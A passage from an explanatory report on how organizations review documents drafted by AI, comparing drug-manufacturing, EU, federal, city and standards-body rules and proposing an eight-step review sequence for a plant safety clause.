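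Barrett's committee would also slow the process, which has some value. At an August 2026 panel described in the Georgia Municipal Association's *Time, Trust and Invisibility* (2026), Woodstock Mayor Michael Caldwell argued that residents use the time a zoning case is pending to learn about it and prepare to speak. If AI shortens that time to days, he said, officials will have to deliberately add pauses back. The hearing that Kingsland did not hold would have provided such a pause.

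Other Georgia cities have adopted more general measures on AI. Mableton adopted an AI policy, added it to the employee handbook and then trained its staff. An Atlanta commission on AI finished its work in May 2026, and an advisory board now holds public meetings every quarter. Residents could ask there how the city drafts its ordinances, although the board's role is to oversee AI in general rather than review texts.

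In *LLMs in Municipal Practice*, McKamie proposes that a supervising attorney review and sign off on everything AI produces in a Texas city attorney's office, and that research done with AI have two reviewers. These are one lawyer's proposals to the profession, and no city has to follow them.

### The rules side by side

| Practice | US drug manufacturing rules | EU draft Annex 22, for language models in non-critical uses | US memorandum M-25-21, for high-impact uses | San José | Centralia, from press coverage |
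|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Left out | Left out | Requires a public inventory of uses, but no label on documents | Requires a label if text is wholly AI-generated or sounds like it | Not reported |
| Named approver | Requires the quality unit | Would make qualified staff responsible | Left out for individual documents | Makes the user accountable | Not reported |
| Source checking | Requires a check for accuracy and compliance, according to the FDA | Would require staff to ensure that output suits its purpose | Left out for individual documents | Requires it | Requires staff to verify accuracy |
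| Kept prompts and versions | Requires approval of changes, leaves out prompts | Optional records | Left out | Applies public records rules to saved chats | Not reported |
| Independent review | Requires it | Optional | Requires it for the AI use, not the document | Recommends several reviewers for high-risk uses | Not reported |
| Trial with users | Left out for the text, though firms must validate the process | Optional tests of the model | Requires tests of the system, not the document | Left out | Not reported |
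| Monitoring after issue | Requires firms to record and justify departures from procedure | Optional, for the model | Requires it for the system | Left out | Not reported |

None of the five requires testing the drafted text with the people who will follow it. The drug rules come closest, because a firm has to run its process to validate it, and an operator might then notice that a written step cannot be done.

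### Older rules that cover any drafter

Some organizations had strong review practices long before language models, and those practices apply equally to drafts by models and by engineers. Standards bodies are particularly careful with words that show whether a provision is binding. The drafting rules of ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations, reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permission. The style manual of IEEE, an engineering association, does the same and forbids using "must" for a requirement. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, defines "MUST", "SHOULD" and "MAY", but the definitions apply only when the words are in capitals.

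Legislative drafters also have conventions, which vary. The UK's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts government bills, discourages "shall" in its guidance, and its drafters often use "must" instead. A model that copies a clause from British legislation into an IEEE standard could therefore use the wrong binding word, even if it copies the clause exactly. Such conventions make checking easier, though, because a simple program can list every "shall", "should" and "may" for a reviewer to approve.

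The IETF also keeps successive versions of its drafts in public for anyone to compare. A specification can reach the IETF's highest level only after at least two independent teams have built working products from it that communicate with each other. This is a demanding user trial because, if the text leaves out a necessary step, two teams that have only the text are likely to fill the gap differently, and their products may fail to connect. Many internet standards never reach that level, but companies use them anyway.

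After the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published guidance on preparing emergency procedures for nuclear plants. It recommends checking that the text is technically correct, and then that operators can use it, for example on a simulator or by walking through the steps in the control room. The commission's quality rules also require authorized staff to review and approve documents and any changes to them. A model's rewrite of a controlled procedure would therefore need approval again, as it would in drug manufacturing.

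Guidance on AI in aviation mostly covers uses other than drafting documents. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 AI roadmap concerns the safety of AI used in aircraft and flight operations. Much like the European draft for drug makers, it distinguishes systems that have stopped learning from those that continue to learn. It does not set out how to review a maintenance manual drafted by a model.

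### Using a second model as the reviewer

Some organizations already use a model to check another model's work, but they have published few results. San José's guidelines describe one such check for translations, in which an employee opens a new chat and asks ChatGPT to translate the text back into English. The city calls this "suboptimal" and prefers someone fluent in both languages. The check can miss errors. For example, a model might translate "relief valve" with a term that local workers use for a different valve, and ChatGPT could still translate that term back as "relief valve".

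McKamie's paper on city attorneys contains an error that neither the author nor a model caught. McKamie discloses using four models, and the tasks listed for Claude Opus 4.6 include checking citations. The main text attributes a court's default judgment over invented citations to a federal judge in the Southern District of New York, but the footnote for that sentence cites a case in the Northern District of Illinois, so at least one of them must be wrong. The cited case might well exist, in which case a checker that only looked it up would have passed the footnote.

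In experiments by Fox and colleagues, even the best model reviewer missed most omissions. That is a stronger reason not to rely on a model reviewer than one slip in one paper, which is little evidence of how often models miss such errors. A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first.

A model is more useful for narrow, tedious checks. Michael Owens, the mayor of Mableton, Georgia, said that up to 80% of permit applications are missing something the reviewer needs, and that an automated check for empty fields would remove much of the delay. A program can also check for empty fields in a procedure template that lists the actor, limit and exception, but it would not catch wrong entries.

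The organizations that wrote these rules do not appear to have published how many faults a second model caught or missed, or how often it raised a false alarm. EMA asked its experts what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, which suggests it had not yet seen enough.

### Do people follow the rules?

There is far more evidence that organizations have rules than that people follow them. It is also unclear how many organizations have rules. KBIA cites a survey by Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments, in which a third of public sector leaders had a defined AI policy and almost half reported experimenting with AI tools. McKamie reports that about 21 of roughly 22,000 US cities and counties had published a policy as of mid-2025. But his source is an analysis of 21 publicly available policies, so 21 may be only the number its researchers studied.

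Drug manufacturing has the best enforcement of review requirements. FDA inspectors visit plants, read the procedures and can act against a firm that did not review them, as they did with Purolea. But there are too few warning letters to estimate how many firms comply.

Most of the evidence on cities comes from their written policies. San José's anonymous form could show how many types of use staff report, but not whether anyone checked a particular document. Centralia's ordinance is only weeks old. Sanford's reporting on Everett, one of the few outside tests of a city's rule, found several documents without the AI label that the city had told staff to use. Federal inventories can also be incomplete. The Department of Housing and Urban Development's did not list the SweetREX tool.

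A city could audit its reviews without much difficulty. It could pick 20 recent policies at random, ask who drafted each one and with what tools, and look for a record of the review. This would let it estimate how often staff followed the procedure. To find out whether the reviews worked, it would also have to check the approved texts for faults.

### A review sequence for the hatch clause

A plant could combine these practices into one sequence. No organization is known to use all of it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

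1. **List what the clause must protect.** Before anyone sees a draft, an engineer and an operator each write down the hazards, the fixed limits and who may grant exceptions. Experiments outside safety engineering support forming an independent judgment first. It works only if both people get enough time.
2. **Collect the sources.** Staff gather the approved clause, the hazard analysis, the equipment manual and a current diagram of the feed line, and give them to the model. This is the industry article's advice. The case for it is an argument, not a measurement.
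3. **Save the request and the draft.** The record should include the model's name and version and any instruction about length, tone or downtime. Saved prompts let outsiders trace the faults in Kingsland's ordinances and the reasons for the cancelled humanities grants. Those are single cases, and they show that prompts help to explain a fault after the event, not that keeping them prevents one.
4. **Compare the draft with the approved clause.** Software lists every changed word. The reviewer then gives a separate answer on the actor, binding word, action, condition, threshold and exception. Software finds changed words reliably. Separate answers improved the performance of model reviewers, but nobody has shown that they help engineers.
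5. **Check the draft against the two lists and the sources.** The reviewer looks for a step that deals with each hazard and confirms that the manual supports each limit. A second model can answer the same narrow questions afterwards as an extra check. Checklists have some experimental support.
6. **Try it out.** An operator who did not help write the clause follows it on a safe test rig with the feed line under pressure. The crew should also act out a stuck gauge and a request for an exception. Nuclear plants have long experience with trials like this, but there is little experimental evidence for text that a model wrote.
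7. **Name the approver.** Someone who did not draft the clause signs it and records what they checked. Drug manufacturers must already have a separate unit approve such documents. How many faults that approval catches is unknown.
8. **Watch what happens after issue.** Supervisors record when crews depart from the clause and why, and the plant repeats the review when the equipment or the text changes. Ashraf and colleagues showed that such departures are common enough to learn from. The plant can also plant errors in test drafts from time to time to measure its reviewers, as researchers have done with radiologists.

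Most documents would not need the whole sequence. Pharmaceutical Technology's article suggests a lighter review for an internal training outline than for a master production record. Similarly, a plant could use only the version comparison and a signature for a paragraph about filling in the shift log. The plant should use its hazard analysis to decide which paragraphs need the whole sequence.
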